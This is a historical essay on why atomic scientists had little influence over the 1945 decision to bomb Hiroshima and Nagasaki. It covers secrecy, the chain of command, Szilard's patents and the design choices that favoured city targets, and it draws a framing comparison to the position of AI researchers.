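# Why atomic scientists had little influence on the use of the bomb in 1945, and what that implies for AI researchers

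## The bomb project, its scientists and who could decide

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran it from September 1942. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the months before, some of the project's scientists tried and failed to persuade the government to give a demonstration or warning first, and to weigh the arms race that they expected a surprise attack to set off.

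The scientists' lack of influence over the bomb's use is puzzling because they had done so much to get the project started. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable. Roosevelt heard its contents on 11 October and had a committee at work ten days later. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, treats that approval as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. The committee was slow, so scientists intervened again in 1941. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why the Americans had not answered a British report that a bomb was feasible. He learned that the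 committee's head had filed it away, and he took the findings to Ernest Lawrence, who directed the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. The two then pressed the case in Washington. Gosling gives more of the credit to the British report itself, but on either account scientists had persuaded the US government to try to build the bomb.

Szilard tried the same route in the spring of 1945. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, this time asking him to see Szilard about the long-term consequences of the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*).

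The scientists were divided over using the bomb. Most of the organised dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, while four of the most eminent physicists on the project advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Officials did listen to some scientists in 1945, so the question is why those who objected had so little effect.

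The question now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence, because they too may have others decide how their work is used. Ord wrote his study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, though he warns against treating the bomb's history as a prediction of what will happen with AI.

### Sites and scale

An atomic bomb needs one of two materials, uranium-235 or plutonium, and the project spent most of its money on making them. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it physically, in vast plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Plutonium came from reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The Met Lab had built the first working reactor in 1942, and the DuPont company used the lab's research to design Hanford. Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed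 and assembled the bombs.

In the spring of 1945, the project had about 79,000 construction workers and plant operators at Oak Ridge, 6,500 operators at Hanford, where construction was essentially over, and 6,100 people at Los Alamos, according to *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945).

According to Ord, around 500,000 people worked on the project over its lifetime, with employment peaking at a little over 125,000 in June 1944. Only some 6,000 to 10,000 of the 500,000, or 1–2%, were scientists, according to an estimate he obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation. All the theoretical and practical scientific work took 8% of the budget, compared with 60% for Oak Ridge and 20% for Hanford. Ord adds that spending is a poor guide to how much the scientists mattered, because no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the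 war, whatever it was willing to pay.

The government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves took over, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak in 1944, the project used about 0.4% of American GDP. Gosling gives a higher total, roughly $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Either sum was very large for a single weapon that might not work, but small compared with the cost of the whole war. Ord estimates that his own, lower total would have paid for nine days of American war spending.

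### Who answered to whom in 1945

A scientist with a view on the use of the bomb was at the bottom of a short chain of command. Scientists reported to the head of their laboratory, who was Oppenheimer at Los Alamos and the physicist Arthur Compton at the Met Lab. Both men answered to Groves, who answered to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson answered to the President, who from 12 April 1945 was Harry Truman.

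Groves also had a military superior, General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff. Groves (1963) said in an interview that he reported to Marshall on military matters and to Stimson on everything else, chiefly the political and post-war effects of the bomb. An article on the History News Network notes that Marshall was formally responsible for overseeing the project but had infrequent contact with Groves. This gave Groves a great deal of control. He told his interviewer that the decision whether to use the bomb was the President's and not his. But he appointed the group that proposed the target cities, and he wrote the attack order that Stimson and Marshall issued.

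Several committees worked alongside this chain of command, and a few scientific administrators sat on them. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, belonged to the Top Policy Group, which Roosevelt made responsible in 1941 for broad policy on uranium. Its other members were Stimson, Marshall and the Vice President. Bush also chaired the Military Policy Committee, with Conant as his alternate. This committee planned the project's military policy, and Groves was its executive officer. Gosling records that Bush hoped it would give scientists better access to decisions.

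In the spring of 1945, Groves set up the Target Committee, a group of Army Air Forces officers and project personnel, to propose target cities. That same spring, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a mainly civilian group that he chaired, to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, who was Arthur's brother and president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Accounts differ on whether Stimson asked the committee to advise on using the bomb. The official function that the Nuclear Museum quotes covers wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and legislation, but not whether or how to use the bomb. Gosling includes wartime use in the committee's charge, and the committee did make recommendations about it. A Scientific Panel of four physicists (Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi) advised the committee but did not belong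 to it.

The U.S. Army's official history (1957) describes the final decision as Truman's alone, though he relied heavily on his senior advisers. Historians disagree about how much he decided, and the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that has published many of the declassified papers, sets out their positions. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice between several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption, inherited from Roosevelt's administration, that the bomb would and should be used. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, holds that Truman's decision amounted to leaving existing plans alone. If Norris is right, there was no ongoing argument in the President's office for the objectors to win, and they needed someone in the chain of command to stop a plan that would otherwise run to completion.

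### Chronology, 1939 to 1945

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's chronology. The date of the Franck Report, in which a Met Lab committee argued against an unannounced attack, comes from Byers, and the date of Szilard's petition comes from Ord.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
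| 21 October 1939 | Roosevelt's Uranium Committee meets for the first time |
| June 1940 | Bush takes charge of a new National Defense Research Committee, which absorbs the Uranium Committee |
| 14 July 1941 | Bush and Conant receive the British report that a bomb is feasible |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush briefs Roosevelt, who tells him to find out whether a bomb is possible and at what cost |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
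| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt gives the Army responsibility for building the plants |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes command |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos |
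| 30 September 1944 | Bush and Conant urge international agreements to prevent an arms race |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes President |
| 25 April 1945 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the project |
| Late April 1945 | The Target Committee begins work |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 31 May–1 June 1945 | The Interim Committee meets and favours using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning |
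| 11 June 1945 | Met Lab scientists complete the Franck Report |
| 16 June 1945 | The Scientific Panel reports that it sees no acceptable alternative to military use |
| 21 June 1945 | The Interim Committee sides with the Panel |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert |
| 17 July 1945 | Szilard and 69 others sign a petition to Truman |
| 25 July 1945 | Stimson and Marshall issue the order to attack |
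| 26 July 1945 | The Allies call on Japan to surrender, in the Potsdam Declaration |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 8 August 1945 | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

The order of 25 July named four possible targets (Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki) and let the bomber group attack from about 3 August as soon as the weather allowed. It went out nine days after the test and a day before the Allies published their demand for surrender.

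### Leverage, and five proposed reasons for its absence

Leverage means the ability to change a decision. Taking part in the discussion or being right is not enough. A person or group can have leverage by persuading whoever decides, by withholding something the decision depends on, or by holding a vote or a veto.

The scientists used persuasion in 1939 and 1941. It is the least demanding form of influence because it requires no official position or bargaining power. But it works only if the person trying it reaches someone with authority while the matter is still open, and is believed.

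Refusal works differently, because it does not require anyone to change their mind. Its strength depends on how easily the project can go on without whoever refuses. DuPont was hard to replace in the autumn of 1942, when Groves wanted the company to build and run the plutonium works. According to Gosling, its managers resisted and rated the chances of success as low, but took the job after Groves appealed to their patriotism. Had they declined, the project would presumably have lost time. First-rate physicists were also scarce, which suggests that a large enough group of scientists could have slowed the project by refusing, at least while much of the design remained to be done. Hardly anyone refused. Byers remarks that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to carry on, even once Germany's defeat was close, and names the physicist Joseph Rotblat as the notable exception.

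A vote or veto is a formal right over the outcome. Britain had a veto on paper, because under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, as Groves summarised it for Stimson, neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. Stimson had a veto in practice, and used it to remove Kyoto from the target list, although Groves recalled asking him to reconsider at least half a dozen times. Bush, Conant and Karl Compton had a say as members of the Interim Committee. None of the Met Lab scientists who objected had a vote or veto, so they could only try to persuade others or refuse work.

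Participants and later writers have offered five explanations for why the objectors' leverage came to so little:

- Knowledge was divided, since under the rule of compartmentalization each worker learned only what the worker's own task required, and few scientists could see the weapon, the war and the plans for use together.
- Groves controlled the channels between the laboratories and Washington, so that objections had to travel through the organisation whose plans they challenged.
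- The objections came late, and Groves himself made a point of saying that the group who opposed using the bomb did not speak up until Germany had been beaten.
- The government had committed itself to a nearly finished weapon, with money and careers at stake, and in March 1945 Groves noted that flinching from its use would make a "complete mess" of, among other things, the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work (Byers reprints the note).
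- Civilian officials deferred to military planning, as when the Interim Committee recorded on 1 June that the final choice of target was "essentially a military decision".

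## 1939 to 1943: scientists lose their say in policy and knowledge is divided

### Why the advice to build succeeded

In October 1939 Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took Einstein's letter to the White House. According to Gosling, the President was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, and was persuaded only when Sachs returned for breakfast the next morning. The argument was that German scientists might build a bomb first and that Hitler would use it. Szilard and two other Hungarian physicists, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, felt they had a duty to warn Americans of this danger.

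Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, that American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they barely knew what to do. A small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard therefore did most of the early lobbying. Smyth lists Szilard, Wigner, Teller and Sachs among those at the Uranium Committee's first meeting. For a while, the people who had asked for the programme met directly with the officials running it.

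In 1941 the advice passed through better-known people. After Oliphant had won over Lawrence, Lawrence convinced Arthur Compton, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky convinced Conant, according to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, as quoted in a blog post of the same name by fiefoe (2021). Conant recalled that Compton's and Lawrence's views "counted heavily with Bush", but he thought the British report mattered more. The report reached him officially on 3 October. Six days later Bush took its findings to Roosevelt without waiting for Compton's committee to finish an American review, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

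Several things made this advice easy to accept. No official could judge whether a bomb would work, so the government needed physicists to tell it. The advice also served the government's existing aim of not falling behind Germany. It required little commitment at first, since on 9 October Roosevelt approved only an inquiry and kept the decision on production for himself. The expected cost was also low. The British report estimated $20 million for a plant, and Compton's committee estimated $50–100 million for uranium separation, whereas Ord calculates that the American uranium-235 plants eventually cost more than 40 times the British figure. Advice against using the bomb had none of these advantages in 1945. Following it would have meant giving up something officials had already paid for, and it concerned questions of war and diplomacy on which they did not think they needed a physicist.

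### October 1941: Roosevelt reserves policy to a small group

The scientists lost their say in policy at the same meeting, on 9 October 1941, that gave them their programme. Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace that scientists in Britain advised on how to use the weapon, which American scientists did not yet do. By Ord's account, which follows Rhodes, Roosevelt decided to keep it that way and gave policy to the Top Policy Group. Roosevelt was still interested in the long-term questions. He and Bush talked at some length that day about controlling the bomb after the war, although a Department of Energy history finds that nothing came of the discussion.

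*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), dated 9 March, describes the arrangement. General policy and international relations were "limited for the present" to the Top Policy Group's five members, and a separate group of physicists, chemists and engineers handled the technical side. The policy group had some technical training, since Bush was an engineer and Conant a chemist, but it had no member from the laboratories. Stimson did not ask the project's working physicists for advice on policy until May 1945, more than three years later, when he consulted four of them.

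Bush then told the scientists that they were not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord adds that Bush's diaries show one of his aims was to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had just helped him make the case for expansion. So the exclusion applied first to supporters of expansion, before there was any dissent over the bomb's use to respond to. The new organisation chart had a similar effect. Smyth notes that Compton, Lawrence and the other programme chiefs were in theory responsible only for their own divisions, and took their problems to Conant and Lyman Briggs, the old committee's head, or occasionally to Bush.

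Bush also saw recruitment as a way of keeping people quiet. In February 1942 the Navy refused Compton a security clearance because he had signed some political petitions, and Bush overruled it. He explained that a scientist with doubtful politics might be safer inside the project, under an oath and observation, than outside it. If the work came close to practical results, he wrote, it would be well to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces Bush's letter and Roosevelt's note of 11 March 1942 demanding "absolute secrecy", which project leaders later treated as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret.

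Ord thinks that shutting the scientists out was a large mistake, because they did much of the best early thinking on atomic policy and the politicians spent so little time on it. He suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from them and made clear that the advice was not binding. This would have improved the discussion but given the scientists no leverage, since officials could still have ignored the advice.

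Responsibility for using the weapon soon moved closer to the Army. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) records that a conference on 23 September 1942, six days after Groves took command, put the new Military Policy Committee in charge of developing and manufacturing atomic bombs and "of the plans for their use as a weapon". Its members were Bush, Conant and three officers: Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves. The conference took place ten weeks before Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction.

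Even this committee came to depend on Groves for information. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled Bush complaining that the committee no longer mattered, because Groves knew so much more about the work that its members had become "completely ineffective". Groves disagreed, pointing out that they could go to Stimson or the President if they were ever dissatisfied with him. That gave them real power, but only over Groves's management, and only if they knew enough to be dissatisfied.

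### How Groves divided the knowledge

Scientists, beginning with Szilard, brought secrecy into nuclear physics before the Army did. In the 1930s he tried to keep his idea of a chain reaction secret, a practice British physicists found entirely alien, according to Physics Today (1976). In 1939 he pressed Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to stay quiet about chain reactions, but Joliot-Curie's team published. By the spring of 1940 a committee of the National Research Council was persuading most American scientists to withhold papers on fission, and from June the civilian research office required compartmentalization, document classification and staff clearances. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes all this as the foundation on which the Army built.

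The Army extended the rule to nearly everything. Managers were to organise staff into small teams, each working on its own part and forbidden to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Engineers split up plant blueprints so that no one could work out the whole from one part, and plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge a plausible but false account of what they were making.

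Clearances came from the security staff of the Manhattan District, the Army engineering organisation that ran the project. Investigators looked more closely at doubtful cases, such as scientists who had recently arrived from countries under Axis control. But Groves could overrule them, and did so for Oppenheimer. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party" and suggested, as one option, replacing him. Groves ordered his clearance in July, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

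Szilard had no such protection. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves disliked him from the start and suspected that he might be an enemy agent. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter to have him interned as an "enemy alien", but never sent it. Groves's treatment of the two men suggests that he tolerated security risks more in people who were harder to replace.

Laboratories could exchange information only under written agreements. Anything an agreement did not cover needed special permission from the district engineer, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, or from Groves himself. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to decide what information the Met Lab and Los Alamos could share. They agreed to allow exchanges only if these would benefit the work at both sites, and ruled out exchanges about production reactors, military weapons and the schedules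 of various developments. They also named the people at each site who could take part, and limited them to formal reports, secret letters and approved visits or conferences. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago and talk in person. Physicists at the two sites had no authorised way to compare views on the weapon.

Scientists found it no easier to take the matter to the public. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. The press complied voluntarily but sometimes lapsed, so the Manhattan District's staff came to check some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Los Alamos began regular mail censorship in late 1943.

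Groves also gained control of the people who enforced the rules. Major John Lansdale's counterintelligence group worked from the Pentagon but reported directly to Groves. When the War Department decentralised counterintelligence at the start of 1944, Groves had the group moved into the Manhattan District and made Lansdale his special assistant. Undercover agents worked in offices, laboratories and plants, and agents also served as bodyguards and drivers for Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi. Groves drew on their reports when he briefed the two policy committees. A scientist who objected to the project's plans would therefore be objecting to the man who ran its investigators and reported their findings to Washington.

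Congress controlled the money, so it obtained an exception to the rule that had held against the project's own scientists. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and with Roosevelt's approval Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed the leaders of both parties in the House. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who sat on the Appropriations Committee, refused to approve more funds without an explanation. In a letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Engel threatened to attack the budget and air the rumours in public. Stimson and a colleague talked him out of objecting on the House floor, but had to promise him a visit to some of the project's installations. That May, Engel and four other congressmen spent two days inspecting Oak Ridge, but he did not find out how the government meant to use the bomb.

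### Groves's reasons

Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security, but he also thought it made people more productive by making them "stick to their knitting". The project existed to produce a particular weapon, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. Security was meant to keep the design from Germany, and also to let the Allies use the bomb with the greatest possible surprise. Scientists later proposed a demonstration or a specific warning, either of which would have given away that surprise, so the rules conflicted with their proposals years before anyone made them. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, adds that Roosevelt meant the secrecy to keep out the Soviet Union as well as Germany.

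In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg argues that Groves understood that the scientists were crucial, but saw their work as one of many critical components. He faults other histories for dwelling on the brilliance of the physicists. Historians have often treated Groves instead as a small-minded Army bureaucrat, as Isenstein (1995) notes in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, a profile of Goldberg's research on him. If Goldberg is right, Groves could have ignored the scientists' views on policy without despising them. He saw them as one group of specialists among several, and he would not have expected the engineers who built Hanford to advise on targets either.

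His claim about efficiency is harder to accept. Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without compartmentalization. He said nobody had put together separate findings about producing uranium-235. Szilard was the policy's fiercest critic, and the delay he described seems to have occurred mostly before the Army took over. But less hostile people, including Compton and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, also thought the rules slowed the work. In September 1945 James Franck, the physicist who chaired the Met Lab committee behind the Franck Report, said the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had to be, but at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

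The rules also failed to stop the most determined spies. No German espionage was uncovered, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed much of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. American counterintelligence did not learn of the leaks at Los Alamos until after the war.

### Early complaints and Szilard's patents

In the autumn of 1942 the Chicago scientists were already complaining that work on the bomb was too slow. Bush's report that December warned that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, and Szilard feared that the war would end before the Americans were ready. In memoranda to Compton, Szilard (1942) complained that nobody had clear responsibility for producing uranium metal, and proposed small task forces that would cut across the laboratory's divisions. He admitted that he had slightly overstepped his authority by approaching a metal company on a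 hunch.

Compton, however, was shifting the lead from physicists to engineers. On 22 October he told Szilard that engineers would take responsibility for designing the production plants, with physicists supplying ideas and calculations. Physicists would still check the designs on technical grounds, through a committee of referees under Fermi.

Others objected to the secrecy rules. In December 1942 Compton himself suggested freeing more responsible people from compartmentalization. In June 1943 Tolman worried that the new rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer and Teller were troubled by the poor links between Los Alamos and other sites. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". His resignation did not end the policy, since the laboratory could carry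 on without him. The people who complained were trying to finish a weapon, and they won some small adjustments. By early 1944 most staff had accepted the system.

Szilard had a claim to some of the basic inventions behind the reactor, several of them jointly with Fermi, and he had made them before the government began paying him. In 1939 and 1940 he and his colleagues proposed a government corporation to develop atomic energy. The scientists would assign it their patents for nothing, and in return would have adequate representation in running it. This would have given them something close to a vote. The last version went to officials in the summer of 1940, without result.

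Szilard returned to the patents when his own position was in danger. His *Aide Memoir* (1942) records that on Monday 26 October Compton asked him to leave the Met Lab within 48 hours, because his presence made it hard to organise the physicists' work with the engineers. Compton offered him a salary to work in New York. Szilard answered that this would amount to a pension for past services, and that he would rather apply for a patent and receive a royalty. Two days later Compton offered him a separate group at another Chicago institution to design a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth. Szilard called this exile and refused it too.

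An undated draft from the same period explains why he had not taken out patents before. He had mixed feelings about creating such a weapon, since no one could know who would use it or against whom, and he had wanted to be sure that money did not influence his attitude. Now he thought the work was going too slowly and that he could not keep his place for much longer. He had not received full clearance, and the rules barred him from talking to old friends such as Wigner and Teller about a method of setting off an explosion that he himself had proposed. Around the turn of the year he formally offered the government his rights for fair compensation. He would keep a fraction, and the rest would go to a non-profit corporation in which scientists decided how to spend it. He had originally planned for shared control of atomic energy, but now he was asking only for a research fund.

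The bargaining failed. Under American law, a patent holder could sue the government for compensation but could not prevent it from using the invention, so a patent could not have stopped the project. But the Army could keep Szilard out of the laboratory. In August 1943 it ended his employment until he settled the patents, according to UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project*, which also reports his later claim that officials had pressured him into transferring them. A letter from the Atomic Energy Commission gives the price in the 1943 settlement as $15,417.60. Szilard remained at the Met Lab for the rest of the war but was something of a pariah there.

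### What a Met Lab physicist could know in June 1945

The rules were still in force when the Met Lab's scientists began to organise against an unannounced attack. The table compares what officials knew in the early summer of 1945 with what an ordinary physicist in Chicago could learn through authorised channels. The entry on the committees is based on the Interim Committee's minutes of 31 May, which set out what Scientific Panel members could tell their colleagues.

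| Subject | What officials knew | What a Met Lab physicist could officially learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | Los Alamos was preparing a test for July | Nothing: the 1943 agreement excluded time schedules |
| Targets | The Target Committee had proposed cities in May | Nothing: no one in Chicago needed this for the job |
| Invasion plans | On 18 June Truman approved a landing on Kyushu, in southern Japan | Only what the newspapers guessed |
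| Japanese peace feelers | Codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, though the clearest ones, about Soviet mediation, came in July | Only press rumours |
| Committees | The Interim Committee had favoured using the bomb without warning on 1 June | That a committee under Stimson was dealing with control, organisation, legislation and publicity, but not who its other members were |

Some people knew more than this. Szilard remarked that compartmentalization was not very successful, because significant matters gradually leaked through. The main argument of the Franck Report, that a surprise attack would set off an arms race, also did not depend on any of the missing facts. The physicists could work it out from the science and from what they knew of politics. They were much less able to answer the question officials cared about most, how else to end the war, because they could not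 judge whether Japan might surrender without an invasion. They also had little way of knowing when to act. The committee had made its recommendation ten days before the Franck Report was finished, and the committee's published list of duties, as relayed to Chicago, did not mention using the bomb.

### Why Los Alamos was quieter

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's information policy of June 1943 sought a compromise between the open exchange that most scientists wanted and the strict division that Groves wanted, and the scientific staff could hear the laboratory's problems discussed at a weekly colloquium. They understood the weapon better than almost anyone at the Met Lab in Chicago, yet most of the organised objections came from the Met Lab. This suggests that ignorance was not what held the scientists back.

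The stage of the work probably explains more of the difference. By 1945 the major problems at Chicago were largely solved, as the CERN Courier points out, and people there had begun to discuss what would happen after the war, while Los Alamos was working to a deadline. The comparison is not a clean test, though, because the freer discussion at Los Alamos was about physics and engineering. Physicists there knew no more than those at Chicago about invasion plans or Japanese diplomacy.

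Some who understood the bomb well also had their own reasons for not objecting. Teller, who had moved to Los Alamos, declined to join Szilard's petition in a letter of 2 July 1945, which Wellerstein reproduces. He did not feel it was his place to object to how the military used the weapon, and thought that using it in combat might even help to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He felt entitled to pursue only one cause, lifting the secrecy. A difference in information also does not explain why the Scientific Panel endorsed military use while others objected. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel had known next to nothing about Japan's military situation.

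Better information and access did not give scientists influence either. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had seen the project from the inside and met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to argue for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and seeking international control. Churchill rebuffed him. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, and Bohr believed he had when he left the White House that August. Bernstein calls Roosevelt's apparent agreement "genial deception", and Roosevelt's next actions support that reading. In September he and Churchill agreed to reject the proposal and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Soviets.

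Roosevelt also left Bush out of these meetings with Churchill, although Bush belonged to the Top Policy Group and knew nearly everything about the project. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written on 25 September, Bush said he was "much disturbed" that Roosevelt had apparently negotiated post-war atomic relations with Britain without the American group's advice. Bush had the knowledge and access that the Chicago scientists lacked, but Roosevelt still did not have to consult him.

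## 1943 to early 1945: design choices and spending narrow the options

By the time Stimson's committee discussed targets at the end of May 1945, Los Alamos had nearly finished a bomb that was very good at destroying a city and poor for most other military uses. Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, traces this to engineering decisions of 1943 and 1944 that hardly anyone in Washington discussed. On Malloy's account, the designers had been designing it for use against a city for about a year by the spring of 1945, when most histories of the targeting begin. He infers several of the steps from a few memoranda, and warns that the official record is too fragmentary for a definitive account.

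### A fleet at Truk

Early ideas for using the bomb favoured naval targets. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need as little as a kilogram of uranium-235. They expected wind-blown radioactivity to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the bomb, and suggested setting it off as a depth charge near a naval base.

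American officials first discussed targets at a high level on 5 May 1943, at a meeting of the Military Policy Committee. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani 1995) reprints Groves's summary. The committee generally favoured using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, an atoll north of New Guinea. General Styer suggested Tokyo, but the committee wanted the bomb to land in water too deep for easy salvage if it failed to explode. It preferred Japan to Germany because German scientists would learn more from a dud. Malloy finds no sign that concern for civilians played any part.

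The talk was speculative, and officials in Washington hardly discussed targets again for almost two years. In June 1943 Bush complained that he could not get Roosevelt to discuss using the bomb against Japan or its fleet.

Nobody told the scientists that the committee had preferred Japan as the target. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was amazed to hear of it, because he had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, had thought the same. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason they and their colleagues had joined, so some might have refused to build a bomb for use on Japan if they had known. In 1943 a collective refusal could still have slowed the work. Makhijani asks how many would have left, and concedes that this cannot be known from the historical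 record.

It is also unclear how firmly officials had settled on Japan as the target. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". In the second half of 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft the Air Forces never intended to use in Europe. But the choice may partly reflect national pride. When Groves mentioned the British Lancaster as a possible substitute in March 1944, General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, insisted on an American aircraft. *Manhattan*, the Army's history of the project (Jones 1985), reports that in August 1944 Groves thought any further delay would virtually rule out using the bomb on Germany, which suggests he had not yet ruled it out.

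### Los Alamos drops the underwater bomb

Captain William Parsons, a naval officer, ran the Ordnance Division at Los Alamos, which had to turn the physicists' calculations into a weapon that an aircraft could deliver. Soon after the laboratory opened, its scientists began to study attacks on fleets and harbours, presumably because of the committee's discussion.

Oppenheimer, Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann calculated that the blast from a bomb exploding in the air would be of "negligible usefulness against ships", although the bomb's radiation would kill people within two-thirds of a mile. They expected the shock from an underwater explosion to damage ships up to two miles away, but only within about 300 yards in a shallow harbour.

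By November 1943 Parsons's division was designing five weapons, including air-burst and underwater versions of both the uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb. In the uranium bomb, a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. In the plutonium bomb, explosives squeeze the metal inwards (implosion). The engineers seriously considered fitting the uranium gun into the space of a standard torpedo, and ran tests in a pond near the laboratory.

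On 27 December Oppenheimer told Parsons that there were too many designs, and recommended that underwater work be "temporarily postponed". Parsons consulted his group leaders and replied that the underwater work could continue without delaying the rest. In early January he was still asking Conant for an expert in hydrodynamics. Soon afterwards he gave way, and the division put its engineering effort into a bomb that would explode in the air.

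Malloy suggests three reasons for the change: doubts about how well an underwater explosion would work, the difficulty of designing a bomb for underwater delivery, and the wish for some usable weapon as soon as possible. Los Alamos apparently did not consult senior officials in Washington, but those officials contributed indirectly by pressing for speed, since an air-burst bomb was the quickest kind to build. A little theoretical work continued, and in February 1945 the British physicist William Penney concluded that the case for using the bomb underwater against large warships was weak. A 1946 test showed that an underwater explosion was highly effective against such ships even in shallow water.

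The Japanese fleet at Truk, the original target, was gone within weeks of the decision at Los Alamos, so the war would have removed that target anyway. Most of the fleet had already left when American forces attacked in February 1944, according to *Truk Atoll, Japan's own Pearl Harbor, was the original target*, an article on the military website We Are The Mighty. Other naval targets remained, and Marshall was still suggesting a large naval installation in May 1945.

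### Why an air burst suited cities

On 19 May 1944 Parsons told Groves that the "only contemplated method of delivery" was to drop the bomb from about 30,000 feet and explode it well above the ground, relying mainly on blast. The height of the explosion would be chosen to damage as many "structures (dwellings and factories)" as possible beyond repair, assuming the worst plausible performance from the bomb.

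The more powerful the bomb, the higher it should explode, so planning for a weak explosion meant setting the bomb to explode lower. This made sense because exploding it too high was a worse mistake than exploding it too low. Groves explained the calculation in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *American strategy was based upon the assumption...* (2025). Exploding a bomb 14% above its best height would reduce the area of severe damage by a quarter, as would exploding it 40% below that height. In May 1945 the planners still estimated the uranium bomb's power at between 5,000 and 15,000 tons of TNT, for which the best heights ranged from 1,550 to 2,400 feet.

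Parsons measured success by the number of buildings destroyed. A bomb designed to that standard works best on light buildings spread over a wide area, and Japanese cities had many of these. It would do much less damage to bunkers, dugouts, armoured vehicles or warships.

Limited accuracy also favored cities as targets. The aircraft had to fly high to escape the blast, which made a small target hard to find and hit. In September 1944 Parsons worried that the Air Forces made up for missing such targets by sending more and more aircraft on repeated missions, which they could not do with one or two very expensive bombs. A city was easy to find, and large enough that a bomb that missed its aiming point would still destroy a good part of it.

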